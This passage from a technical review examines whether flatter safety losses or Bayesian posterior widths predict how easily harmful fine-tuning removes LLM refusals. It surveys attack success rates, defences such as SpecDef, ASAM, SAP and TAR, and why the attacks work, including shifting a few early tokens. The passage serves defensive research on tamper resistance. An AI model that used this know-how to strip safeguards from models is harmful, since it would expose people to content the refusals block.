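Greater confidence flattens the safety loss but does not reduce the slope of the attacker's loss. The attack does take longer because the margin is larger, but only four times as long, rather than the 95 times one would infer from the posterior width.

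The attacker also doesn't need to search for a steep direction, because the gradient of the attacker's loss points along the gradient of z, the only direction in which the safety loss curves in this example. Almost none of the random noise in a billion weights lies along that direction, whereas harmful fine-tuning follows it from the first step.

Measurements on a real model fit this account. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports the loss and gradient at each position in the answer when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before training, both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

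Safety training had mostly changed how this model began its replies. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the unmodified model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. An attacker therefore has to change the probabilities of only a few tokens, which have the largest gradients. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes how to find such tokens by comparing the probabilities that the aligned and base models assign to each token of a safe reply.

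Springer and colleagues cite sudden safety failures as evidence for their fourth-power law, but the failures would look just as sudden if each prompt's margin fell steadily and many crossed zero within a few steps of one another.

Curvature affects how quickly an attacker can train, but not in the way safety width would suggest. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from the standard result that gradient descent needs a learning rate of about 1/L or less, where L is the highest curvature of the loss the attacker minimises. If L is ten times higher, their bound on the number of steps rises 100-fold for ordinary gradient descent and about threefold for the fastest method that uses only gradients. A flatter landscape lets the attacker take larger steps, so they consider simple flattening unlikely to work as a defence, though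 they leave open whether a more selective reduction in curvature might help.

In the one-token model, those steps can be large. The curvature of the attacker's loss with respect to z never exceeds 0.25, so one step can lower z by almost 4. Compliance becomes more likely than refusal after two steps from p = 0.999, where z is 6.9, and after three steps from p = 0.99999.

Rosati and colleagues also show how to raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. This slows an attacker who uses standard training, but one who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. SpecDef would also tend to narrow the safety posterior, so the model would look more fragile even though it was harder to fine-tune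 with standard training.

Weights that produce the same outputs can respond very differently to training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that behaves well can turn harmful after a single update.

A developer could measure the attacker's gradient directly. Using a set of harmful prompts paired with the openings of compliant answers, the developer would compute the margin z and the squared length of its gradient. In the one-token model, overturning a confident refusal takes a training time of about (z + 1) divided by that squared length. The estimate would cover only the kinds of compliance in the set, and it assumes that the gradient of z changes little during the attack. But it is no harder to compute than a diagonal Fisher matrix, and it describes the loss that the attacker will use.

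## What a posterior with correlations would add

A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a Gaussian posterior with one can, unlike a mean-field posterior, be narrow in a direction that combines a million weights even when the posterior for each weight alone is wide. If the prior is negligible, the predicted damage from any given change in behaviour also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because the covariance changes to match when somebody rescales or mixes the weights without changing the model's replies.

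Other failures would remain, because they come from using a Gaussian around one point. Confident refusals would still look too robust. A Gaussian models the loss as a smooth bowl, so it can't represent a sudden collapse in refusals. It also omits the gradient of the attacker's loss and any change in the Fisher matrix during fine-tuning.

Correlations bring the measure closer to what an attacker does. In the one-token model, a full posterior would show the line along which the attacker moves, but not which way along that line compliance lies or how far. In a real model, moving the weights along the steepest directions of the safety loss might only reword the refusal, because the choice of wording can add far more curvature than the choice to refuse.

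### Adding a few steep directions

The simplest extension keeps one number per weight and adds a few steep directions. The inverse of the covariance matrix becomes

D + c₁v₁v₁ᵀ + c₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

where D is diagonal, each v is a direction and each c its extra curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, D has 0.2 in both diagonal entries, and the single direction (1, 1) with c = 9.9 restores the exact variances. One direction is also enough for the model with a million weights and curvature 100 in one direction. It replaces about half a trillion separate correlations.

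Each added direction has one number per weight. For a model with three billion weights, at 16 bits per number, one direction takes 6 GB and a hundred take 600 GB. A developer who only wants to know how steep the directions are can avoid storing them. With gradients from 100 replies, the 100-by-100 table of their dot products, divided by 100, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix estimated from those replies. Each dot product is a sum over layers, so the developer can compute it one layer at a time.

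A small sample can make the curvature look far more concentrated than it is. Suppose the true Fisher matrix has trace T, spread evenly over a billion directions. The gradients of 100 replies would be almost perpendicular, so a matrix estimated from them would have 100 eigenvalues of about T/100, ten million times the true curvature in any direction. An eigenvalue is good evidence of a steep direction only if it is well above T/100, or if the curvature along that direction stays high on fresh replies.

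SWAG fits a Gaussian with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance to the weights that a model passes through late in training. In 2024 tests by Cong and colleagues on LoRA adapters for Llama-2 7B, SWAG cut average calibration error from 21.8 to 8.1 points. But its covariance reflects how the weights moved under the training loss, so the Gaussian is not a safety posterior.

### Kronecker factors

Another option is to keep the correlations within each weight matrix and drop those between matrices. If a layer receives an input a and the gradient with respect to its output is g, the gradient for its weights is g·aᵀ. The Kronecker-factored approximation treats a and g as independent, which gives

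F ≈ E[a·aᵀ] ⊗ E[g·gᵀ]

where ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has a Fisher matrix with 281 trillion entries, but the two factors have only 34 million between them. For all the layers of Llama-2 7B, the factors would take about 18 billion numbers, less than three times as many as the weights. That is expensive but possible.

Including correlations could greatly reduce uncertainty about the worst direction. The diagonal alone leaves the sharpness in that direction uncertain by a factor of several billion. If the developer knew the exact Fisher matrix for each of the 224 weight matrices in Llama-2 7B's layers, the sharpness in the worst direction across all of them could be at most 224 times the greatest sharpness within any single weight matrix. Kronecker factors only approximate those Fisher matrices, so in practice this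 limit is only a guide.

Correlations between parts of a model can still matter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. During training, changes in the summed curvature of the eight attention heads in the first layer tracked changes in the summed effect of removing each head alone (rank correlation 0.71), but not the effect of removing all eight at once (0.03). The heads compensate for one another, which measuring them separately does not show.

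Cong and colleagues' 2024 results show that ignoring correlations can do real harm. They applied Kronecker-factored and diagonal Laplace approximations to the same adapters.

| Calibration error, in points | No posterior | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 14.5 | 24.2 | 5.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 7.6 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande-medium (pronoun puzzles) | 25.3 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
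| Average of six datasets | 21.8 | 15.3 | 7.3 |

The diagonal version was worse than no posterior on two datasets, but it was the best of the three on WinoGrande-medium. A safety posterior would have to be computed at a released model's weights without first training an adapter. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses Kronecker factors this way at a fixed checkpoint, though for calibration.

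### Posteriors over LoRA weights

Most Bayesian work on large language models avoids the full set of weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter. Even a rank-8 adapter for Llama-2 7B has about six million weights, so its full covariance would have 36 trillion entries. Kronecker factors help less than one might expect, because although one factor is 8 by 8, the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. Laplace-LoRA therefore stores a low-rank version of the larger factor.

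Later methods use simpler posteriors. BLoB learns a separate variance for each entry of the narrow matrix A during training, so its posterior is mean-field again. ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), samples in a space whose dimension equals the adapter's rank. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) scales to models with 14 billion weights, or 30 billion in a mixture-of-experts model. It leaves for future work instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stages in which models usually learn to refuse.

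There is little evidence that these posteriors describe weight space well. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on Qwen3 models and found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number and uses no posterior, was often competitive on the usual tests. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a posterior has the right shape. The models also have little left to learn on these tests, since fine-tuning raised accuracy on one set of science questions only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

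Attaching a new adapter to a released model would not avoid the limits of LoRA. Adapters normally start with B at zero and A random. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model, so A's Fisher entries are zero and its widths stay at the limit set by the prior. The posterior for B covers only changes that pass through the random A, although an attacker with the weights can change the full matrix. With rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, the changes it covers contain on average 0.2% of the squared length of a steep direction in the full matrix.

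### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

A posterior starts from curvature and predicts how much noise a model can take. It is also possible to start with the acceptable damage and search for the noise. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, do this for trained adapters. They look for the largest σ that satisfies

|average score with noise σ − score without noise| ≤ ε

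by binary search, trying a noise level, measuring the score and then moving up or down. The noise has the same size in every direction that the adapter's matrix B can reach. The score can be the negative log-likelihood, with a tolerance of 0.3% of its original value, or accuracy, with a tolerance of 1%.

The search needs no gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds on 500 examples took between 7 and 15 minutes on one A100 GPU with the largest batches. On a combined set of questions, it cut the calibration error of a Llama-2 7B adapter from 4.5 to 1.2 points while accuracy fell by 0.1. Shi and colleagues prove that the search gives the same σ as variational inference with a suitable λ if the log-likelihood loss is convex in σ near zero and the prior is wide enough. Earlier research on generalisation used a very similar search to measure "PAC-Bayes sharpness", which is large when a little noise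 is enough to raise a network's training error by a set amount.

For refusals, the score would be the attack success rate (ASR), and the noise would go into all the weights:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as a rise of five percentage points in coherent harmful answers, and count gibberish separately.
2. Fix the shape of the noise, for example in proportion to the typical weight in each matrix.
3. At each of several noise levels, make many noisy copies and collect their replies to the same harmful prompts.
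4. Report the largest noise level at which the average stays within the tolerance.

This measures the distance to the edge of the safety basin, so saturation does not distort it. Models C and D from the earlier comparison had the same safety width, although D began to comply after a third of the weight change that C needed. If we allow one compliant reply in a hundred, C can withstand noise of 0.95 and D only 0.31, which matches the true ratio. The result also doesn't depend on λ, a prior or the wording of refusals.

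Binary search is reliable only if more noise always does more damage. Peng and colleagues found jailbreak prompts for which some noise made the model safer, so it is better to test a whole range of noise levels, as Shi and colleagues did in one experiment. The number of noisy copies matters more than the number of prompts, because many prompts fail together. If the ASR varies between copies with a standard deviation of 20 points near the edge, the standard error is about six points with ten copies and two with a hundred. Even with many copies, the test measures average damage rather than damage in the worst direction.

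### Measuring the volume of similar models

One can also measure how much of the surrounding weight space behaves like the trained model, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights, pick a random direction, and search for the distance r at which the model's predictions have an average KL divergence of 0.01 from the original ones. In n dimensions, the volume of the region within this boundary is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. Because some directions never change the predictions, Scherlis and Belrose weight the region by the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its starting weights.

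The power n makes the average hard to estimate. For the language model Pythia 31M, a radius 1% longer counts about 10^134,000 times as much, so a few rare directions with long radii determine the average, and a random sample will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for this afterwards. They estimate that the chance of drawing a model like Pythia 31M at random is one in 10^360,000,000, and think such estimates are more likely to understate the volume than overstate it.

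The volume shrank as Pythia trained, and it changed with the cutoff roughly as it would for a quadratic loss. An image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly ended with a smaller volume than a normal one.

However, volume is a poor guide to weak points. Making one direction a hundred times steeper divides the volume by ten, which would only change the exponent from 360,000,000 to 360,000,001. The individual radii are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose show that nearly all random radii of a high-dimensional ellipsoid have about the same length, which depends on the average curvature. If refusals were the criterion, a typical radius would be the width of the safety basin.

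In their test on a network of 4,810 weights, using the diagonal of the Hessian to choose which directions to sample improved the estimate a great deal, but using the full Hessian, which also captures correlations between weights, hardly helped. They suspect that the flattest directions at the centre do not quite line up with the longest directions of the region. If that also happens in large models, a full covariance could be accurate for tiny weight changes but misleading for changes big enough to break refusals.

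### The local learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a related measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. If the volume shrinks roughly like ε^k, the LLC is k. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to k, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. The definition therefore works even where the Hessian is zero and a Gaussian has no sensible width.

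To estimate the LLC, researchers sample weights from a distribution that favours low loss and stays near the trained model, then multiply the average rise in loss by λ. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give the result, which in the notation used for posterior variance is

½ · Σᵢ λμᵢ / (λμᵢ + s₀)

where μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. When the prior is strong, this is proportional to the trace. When it is weak, every curved direction adds about ½, whether its curvature is 1 or 100. The LLC then counts how many directions the data constrain, and a very steep one counts no more than the others.

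*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the LLC predicts tolerance to weight changes in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98, with some checkpoints left out). The LLC had a similar but looser relationship with tolerance to noise proportional to each weight, and no simple relationship with tolerance to noise of equal size in every weight. Both the LLC and the fineness of rounding needed rise during training, so the number of training steps would predict much the same thing. Each LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

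The standard sampler is also unreliable. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that it can return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning signs. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the sampler moved each weight by several times a weight's typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the changes small enough to preserve the predictions, the corrections to the quadratic formula were well under 1%. The LLC therefore added almost no information beyond the Fisher eigenvalues close to the trained weights, at least for bracket matching.

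Nobody appears to have applied local volume or the LLC to refusals. The closest work is *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling to reduce biases in reward models, the models that score replies during training. The mathematics does not rule out refusals. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the LLC estimate makes sense near a local minimum of any loss, not only the training loss, and Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring volume on a narrow set of tasks. A released model may not be at a minimum of its safety loss, but it is always at a minimum of the KL divergence from its own original replies, so using that divergence would make the measures well defined. However, the gradient of the divergence is always zero at that minimum, so the measures would miss any slope towards compliance.

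## Whether flatter training makes safeguards harder to remove

If a wide posterior makes refusals more durable, training that widens it should make them harder to remove. Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained to have a flatter loss, can give better evidence than comparing unrelated models, because researchers control how the versions differ. But methods that flatten the loss usually change other things too. They can make a model more confident in its refusals, enlarge its weights or train it on more safety data, and any of these might protect refusals regardless of flatness. None of the experiments measured posterior width, so they provide evidence only about flatness in general.

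### Random noise and rounding

One way to widen a safety basin is to train the model under the noise it should tolerate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did this with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients by comparing losses. It picks a random Gaussian direction v and measures the loss on both sides of the current weights:

ĝ = v · [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β)

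Averaged over many directions, ĝ approaches the gradient of the expected loss under Gaussian weight noise with standard deviation β. Descending along ĝ therefore lowers the same expected loss as a variational fit with fixed variance.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct first received 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then ten zeroth-order steps on the four layers where noise and rounding had raised the safety loss most. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the HarmBench requests.

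| Change to the model | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After ten zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

(Level 2 can't be the standard deviation per weight, because noise that large would swamp the weights, so these figures are not comparable with a posterior width.)

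Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order steps lowered the ASR by a further one to two and a half points in three of the four altered versions, but flatness may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues repeated the refinement on two other sets of four layers, chosen with standard pruning scores, and all three refined models had the same ASR under weight noise, 10.7%. When the ten steps covered every layer, the ASR under weight noise stayed at 12.0%. Something the three layer-targeted runs share, perhaps the 16-bit format of their saved weights, would explain this pattern better than flatness. Measured by a count of refusal phrases, the ASR under weight noise rose from 14.7% to 15.6% in one table and to 17.3% in another.

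The gain under rounding is also doubtful. With 4-bit weights and activations, the three choices of layers gave ASRs of 12.3%, 16.7% and 19.3%, compared with 14.7% before refinement. Yet the three models were almost identical before rounding, with the same ASR and perplexities within 0.0002 of each other. A tiny change can push a weight across a rounding boundary, so much of the spread could be chance. If the test used 300 requests, which would fit the reported rates, the improvement from 14.7% to 12.3% is a difference of seven requests.

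One control does favour the method. Ten zeroth-order steps gave a lower average attack success rate than ten more steps of ordinary training, under every kind of change plotted. But the paper does not report the curvature of either model, and ten steps with eight random directions each explore only 80 directions among eight billion. The paper's theorem that one step improves robustness assumes that the gradient is exactly zero at the start. It also defines robustness as the gap between the loss with noise and the loss without it, which can shrink because the loss without noise has risen.

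A repair method produced a much larger gain in noise tolerance. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on the harmless Dolly dataset, which weakened its refusals. They then changed the adapter's weights by approximately

Δθ = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harmful

where L_harmful is the loss on harmful content and H is the Hessian of a loss that mainly covers ordinary examples. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the change long where ordinary abilities are insensitive and short where they are sensitive. If two weights had equal gradients but ordinary curvatures of 100 and 1, the second would move 100 times as far. The method therefore uses curvature to avoid damaging the model's abilities, and does not try to flatten the safety loss.

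They compared the result with LoRA alone and with two other defences. Vaccine trains a model to withstand perturbed embeddings, and SaLoRA adds a fixed module that protects safety features.

| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | VISAGE | Harmful responses without noise |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 21.1 | 24.7% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Curvature-aware repair | 56.1 | 1.5% |

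The comparison with SaLoRA is the most informative because the two models differ by only two percentage points without noise, but their scores on VISAGE, the safety-basin measure, differ by 24. So the repaired model is slightly better without noise, and its refusals also tolerate more noise. A larger logit margin could explain this, since the repair is designed to make harmful answers less probable.

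The repair restored only part of what fine-tuning had removed. When Bach and colleagues forced the first four tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's reply, the repaired model gave harmful answers in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% for LoRA alone and 47.4% for the original model.

Their measurements also show that the shape of a loss may be a poor guide to refusals. Across 330 harmful instructions, Qwen's losses before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.994, although its rate of harmful responses rose from zero to 24.7%. They take the correlation as a sign that the safety behaviour survives somewhere in the weights, but it also means that a measure based on such losses could barely change even after many refusals had failed.

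### Flatness that comes from confidence

Safety training can lower sharpness even when it isn't designed to find flat regions. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue of LLaMA-3-8B under several training methods. It was 25.2 in the base model, 15.0 after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and 9.5 after Dr. DPO, a variant more robust to unreliable preference labels. It was 6.2 after their own method, ShaPO, which adds SAM. Dr. DPO achieved more than four-fifths of ShaPO's reduction without SAM.

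This is unsurprising given the DPO loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability that the safe reply is preferred to the unsafe one. As that probability approaches one, the loss flattens, just as the safety loss does for a confident refusal. A low eigenvalue may therefore mostly show that the model has learned its training pairs well.

ShaPO applies SAM only where the weights seem to matter for safety:

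1. Train a linear classifier to separate safe replies from unsafe ones using the activations of the last layer.
2. Find the 1% of neurons whose effect on the activations best matches the classifier's direction.
3. On every fifth training step, move only those neurons' weights in the direction that raises the preference loss.
4. Compute the gradient at the moved weights and use it to update the whole model.

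In a preliminary test, moving fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen by this ranking, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. Moving randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. This suggests that sensitivity to weight changes is concentrated in a small part of the model.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of SAM by keeping the ordinary DPO loss and varying only which weights SAM moved. The table gives the average ASR on four sets of requests that differ from the training data, as scored by two model judges.

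| Weights that SAM moves | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All weights | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-related neurons | 26.3% | 14.1% |

SAM lowered the ASR by two to three points, and a point or less of that came from choosing the neurons carefully. On requests similar to the training data, the selective version did slightly worse than plain DPO, as scored by the first judge. In the main results, ShaPO had an average ASR of 1.4%, compared with 22.9% for DPO. Most of that difference probably comes from the preference loss, because Dr. DPO alone reached 2.1%.

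These tests changed the prompts but left the finished model's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue that lower sharpness should also protect refusals against weight changes, up to a distance of about √(2(τ − L)/λ_max), where L is the current loss and τ is the highest loss that is still safe. Lowering λ_max from 9.5 to 6.2 would extend this distance by 23% if τ − L stayed the same. The formula assumes that the loss is quadratic and has zero gradient at the current weights, and the reduced sharpness applies only to the selected weights.

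*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a much flatter safety loss can still leave refusals fragile. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each weight matrix, they estimated a safety Fisher matrix from 100 of those requests and took its largest eigenvalue. The safety training reduced this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. If the loss were quadratic, the weights could then move about ten times as far along the steepest direction for the same rise in loss.

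Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to 59.6% in the model with extra safety training, and from 6.2% to 75.4% in the model without it. Refusals did not become ten times as durable in any obvious sense. In Qwen2.5-7B, the version with extra safety training ended up slightly worse, at 67.5% compared with 63.6%.

The model's confidence in its refusals could account for much of the hundredfold change. Guo and colleagues measured gradients for refusals that the model had just learned, on requests from its own training set. If one token decides whether the model refuses, and the model gives the refusing token probability p, that token's contribution to their Fisher estimate is proportional to (1 − p)², because they used fixed refusals instead of sampling replies from the model. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces this contribution a hundredfold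 but only doubles the logit margin, from 2.2 to 4.6. The training could therefore have made refusals about twice as hard to overturn while making the safety width in the affected directions look ten times greater.

### Benign fine-tuning

After the 100 Alpaca examples, the safety loss became sharper again, but only near the model's output. The largest eigenvalue for one matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold, while the eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling. The loss on a control task of science questions became only 1.2 times as sharp for the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the late "routing" that turns recognition into a refusal.

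The location of the change is evidence against a simple loss of confidence, which would tend to raise sharpness in every layer. It's harder to say whether the sharpening caused the refusals to fail, because Guo and colleagues measured both after fine-tuning, and a model that assigns lower probability to refusals would have larger gradients on them anyway.

They looked for the cause by copying activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the difference in logit margin, but only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores come after that layer, so copying its output would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. The recovery experiments are better evidence for their account. Ten safety examples were enough to return the ASR to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning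 on 5,000. The models would probably have needed more if they had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues then tested two gentler ways to fine-tune, LoRA and ASAM. ASAM is the form of SAM that scales each weight's change to its size. They appear to have used it during the benign fine-tuning, not the earlier safety training, so the experiment tests flatness as a precaution for whoever adapts the model. The table shows the ASR after training on 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples.

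| Model and earlier safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning: 100 / 5,000 | ASAM: 100 / 5,000 | LoRA: 100 / 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 75.4% / 71.2% | 63.3% / 68.5% | 2.4% / 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 extra examples | 85.7% / 74.8% | 77.6% / 67.3% | 24.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 extra examples | 59.6% / 67.6% | 42.1% / 49.4% | 11.0% / 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 63.6% / 57.9% | 32.7% / 60.3% | 4.5% / 9.1% |
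| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 extra examples | 72.4% / 69.4% | 18.7% / 52.1% | 0.1% / 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 extra examples | 67.5% / 57.6% | 24.5% / 34.2% | 2.5% / 16.7% |

With 100 examples, ASAM lowered the ASR in all six cases, by an average of 28 points. With 5,000 examples, the average reduction was only 11 points, and the benefit disappeared in the released Qwen model. In the Llama model with the most safety training, however, the reduction was about 18 points with both 100 and 5,000 examples.

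LoRA, which restricts the changes fine-tuning can make but doesn't look for flat regions, protected refusals much better. It lowered the ASR by an average of 63 points with 100 examples and 36 with 5,000. Guo and colleagues say that both methods work by reducing sharpness near the output, but they publish sharpness measurements only for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler possibility is that both methods disturb the model less.

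The results for general knowledge fit this explanation. In the released Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced the MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. The score fell to 35.9% with ASAM and 65.3% with LoRA, so ASAM limited the damage to general knowledge as well as to refusals. These 5,000-example runs are a poor guide to more careful fine-tuning because they damaged the model so severely.

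Some settings may have put ASAM at a disadvantage. Its batches were half as large as those for ordinary fine-tuning, so it took twice as many training steps on the same data. Its radius was also at most a tenth of those Kwon and colleagues used for image classifiers. A larger radius might protect refusals for longer, but that would need testing.

Building flatness in before release would be more useful to a developer, who can't control how other people fine-tune the model. Chen and colleagues tested this by pre-training a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight before computing each gradient. They trained it for eight times the Chinchilla amount (the most compute-efficient amount of training), then fine-tuned it on Alpaca with Adam.

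The noise-trained model lost less of its earlier performance than models trained with ordinary AdamW, SAM or continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors. It learned more slowly at first but largely caught up. Models that tolerated noise better also forgot less during fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues found the same relationship with other fine-tuning datasets. This is the best evidence that flatness beforehand can reduce the harm from fine-tuning. However, the experiment measured language ability rather than refusals, because a small model trained only on web text hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

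The comparison with SAM depends heavily on the settings. Noise of 0.01 in each of 127 million weights has an L2 norm of about 113, over 2,000 times SAM's default radius of 0.05. The noise method may therefore have done better because its perturbations were larger, not because average flatness is a better target than worst-case flatness.

Larger weights are another possible explanation. Noise of a fixed size has less effect on larger weights, so training with it favors them. Adam's steps also have a roughly fixed size, so later fine-tuning would change larger weights by a smaller fraction. If this protected the model, an attacker could remove much of the protection by raising the learning rate. Comparing the models' weight sizes, or balancing their weights with Kim's method before fine-tuning, would help separate this effect from flatness.

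Chen and colleagues connect the benefit to their theorem about randomised smoothing, but here, as with Qwen2.5-7B, a single Adam step could move the weights well beyond the distance the theorem covers.

Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen as pre-training continues, and suggest that longer training might make models more robust. Urdshals and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints needed finer rounding, which seems to be evidence of the opposite. But both results could be right, because Urdshals and colleagues measured loss while Chen and colleagues measured task scores.

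Another method perturbs the model's hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer, instead of its weights. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, call it SAP. Each training step has three parts:

1. Use 50 safe and 50 harmful replies to find a weight change that would make the model less safe.
2. Find a small change to the hidden states that makes this unsafe weight change less helpful for the user's task.
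3. Train on the user's task with the altered hidden states.

SAP was tested on three models, each with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on Alpaca. On average, a moderation model flagged 32.5% of replies as harmful before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% after SAP. SAP performed about as well on the task as ordinary fine-tuning, but each step took around two and a half times as long.

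SAP resembles SAM in form, but these results provide little evidence about flatness. SAP maximises the change in the task loss after a small unsafe step. For a short enough step, this change depends on the angle between two gradients rather than on curvature. The models also ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, which suggests that they learned something from the safety examples. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, reached 26.2%.

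In Llama-2-7B, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient direction that improved the task and the one that reduced safety had a cosine above 0.3 in many layers and epochs. In Springer and colleagues' explanation of why benign fine-tuning damages safety, training starts out almost perpendicular to the directions along which safety changes steeply. The overlap in Llama-2-7B is too large for that explanation to be complete.

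### Deliberate tampering

People who want to remove a safeguard have no reason to fine-tune with ASAM or SAP, so only the protection already in the released weights can slow them down. Without such protection, an attack needs very little data, training or computation. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 20 cents, so a defence that made it a hundred times more expensive would raise the cost to only about $20.

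Wu and colleagues tested whether SAP's effect lasted by fine-tuning the finished models on harmful data. After 100 steps, models trained with SAP still gave harmful replies on instruction-following tasks about five percentage points less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was more than 30 points under an attack they designed specifically against SAP. An attacker would choose whichever method worked better, so the smaller gap is a better estimate of the protection.

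The strongest evidence that flatness helps models resist tampering comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model on a little of the removed material to recover the rest. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treated the attack as a small weight change and used SAM to keep the knowledge removed even under the worst such change. This made relearning harder, as did several other smoothing methods, including adding random noise to the weights and averaging them over training. Since these methods have different side effects, flatness is a more plausible cause than it would be if only one of them had worked.

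SAM also suits unlearning better than it suits refusal training. The unlearning loss measures how well the model predicts the removed text, which is what a relearning attacker wants to improve, so lowering the slope of that loss can make the attacker's first steps less effective. With refusals, as the one-token example showed, the safety loss can be almost flat while the attacker's loss remains steep. However, the relearning attacks used little data, so they don't show how long the protection would last against a persistent attacker.

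TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), replaces SAM's single step with a simulated attack. Training repeats the following procedure.

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
3. Compute the gradient that would strengthen the safeguard there, and apply it to the original weights.
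4. Add a second gradient that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

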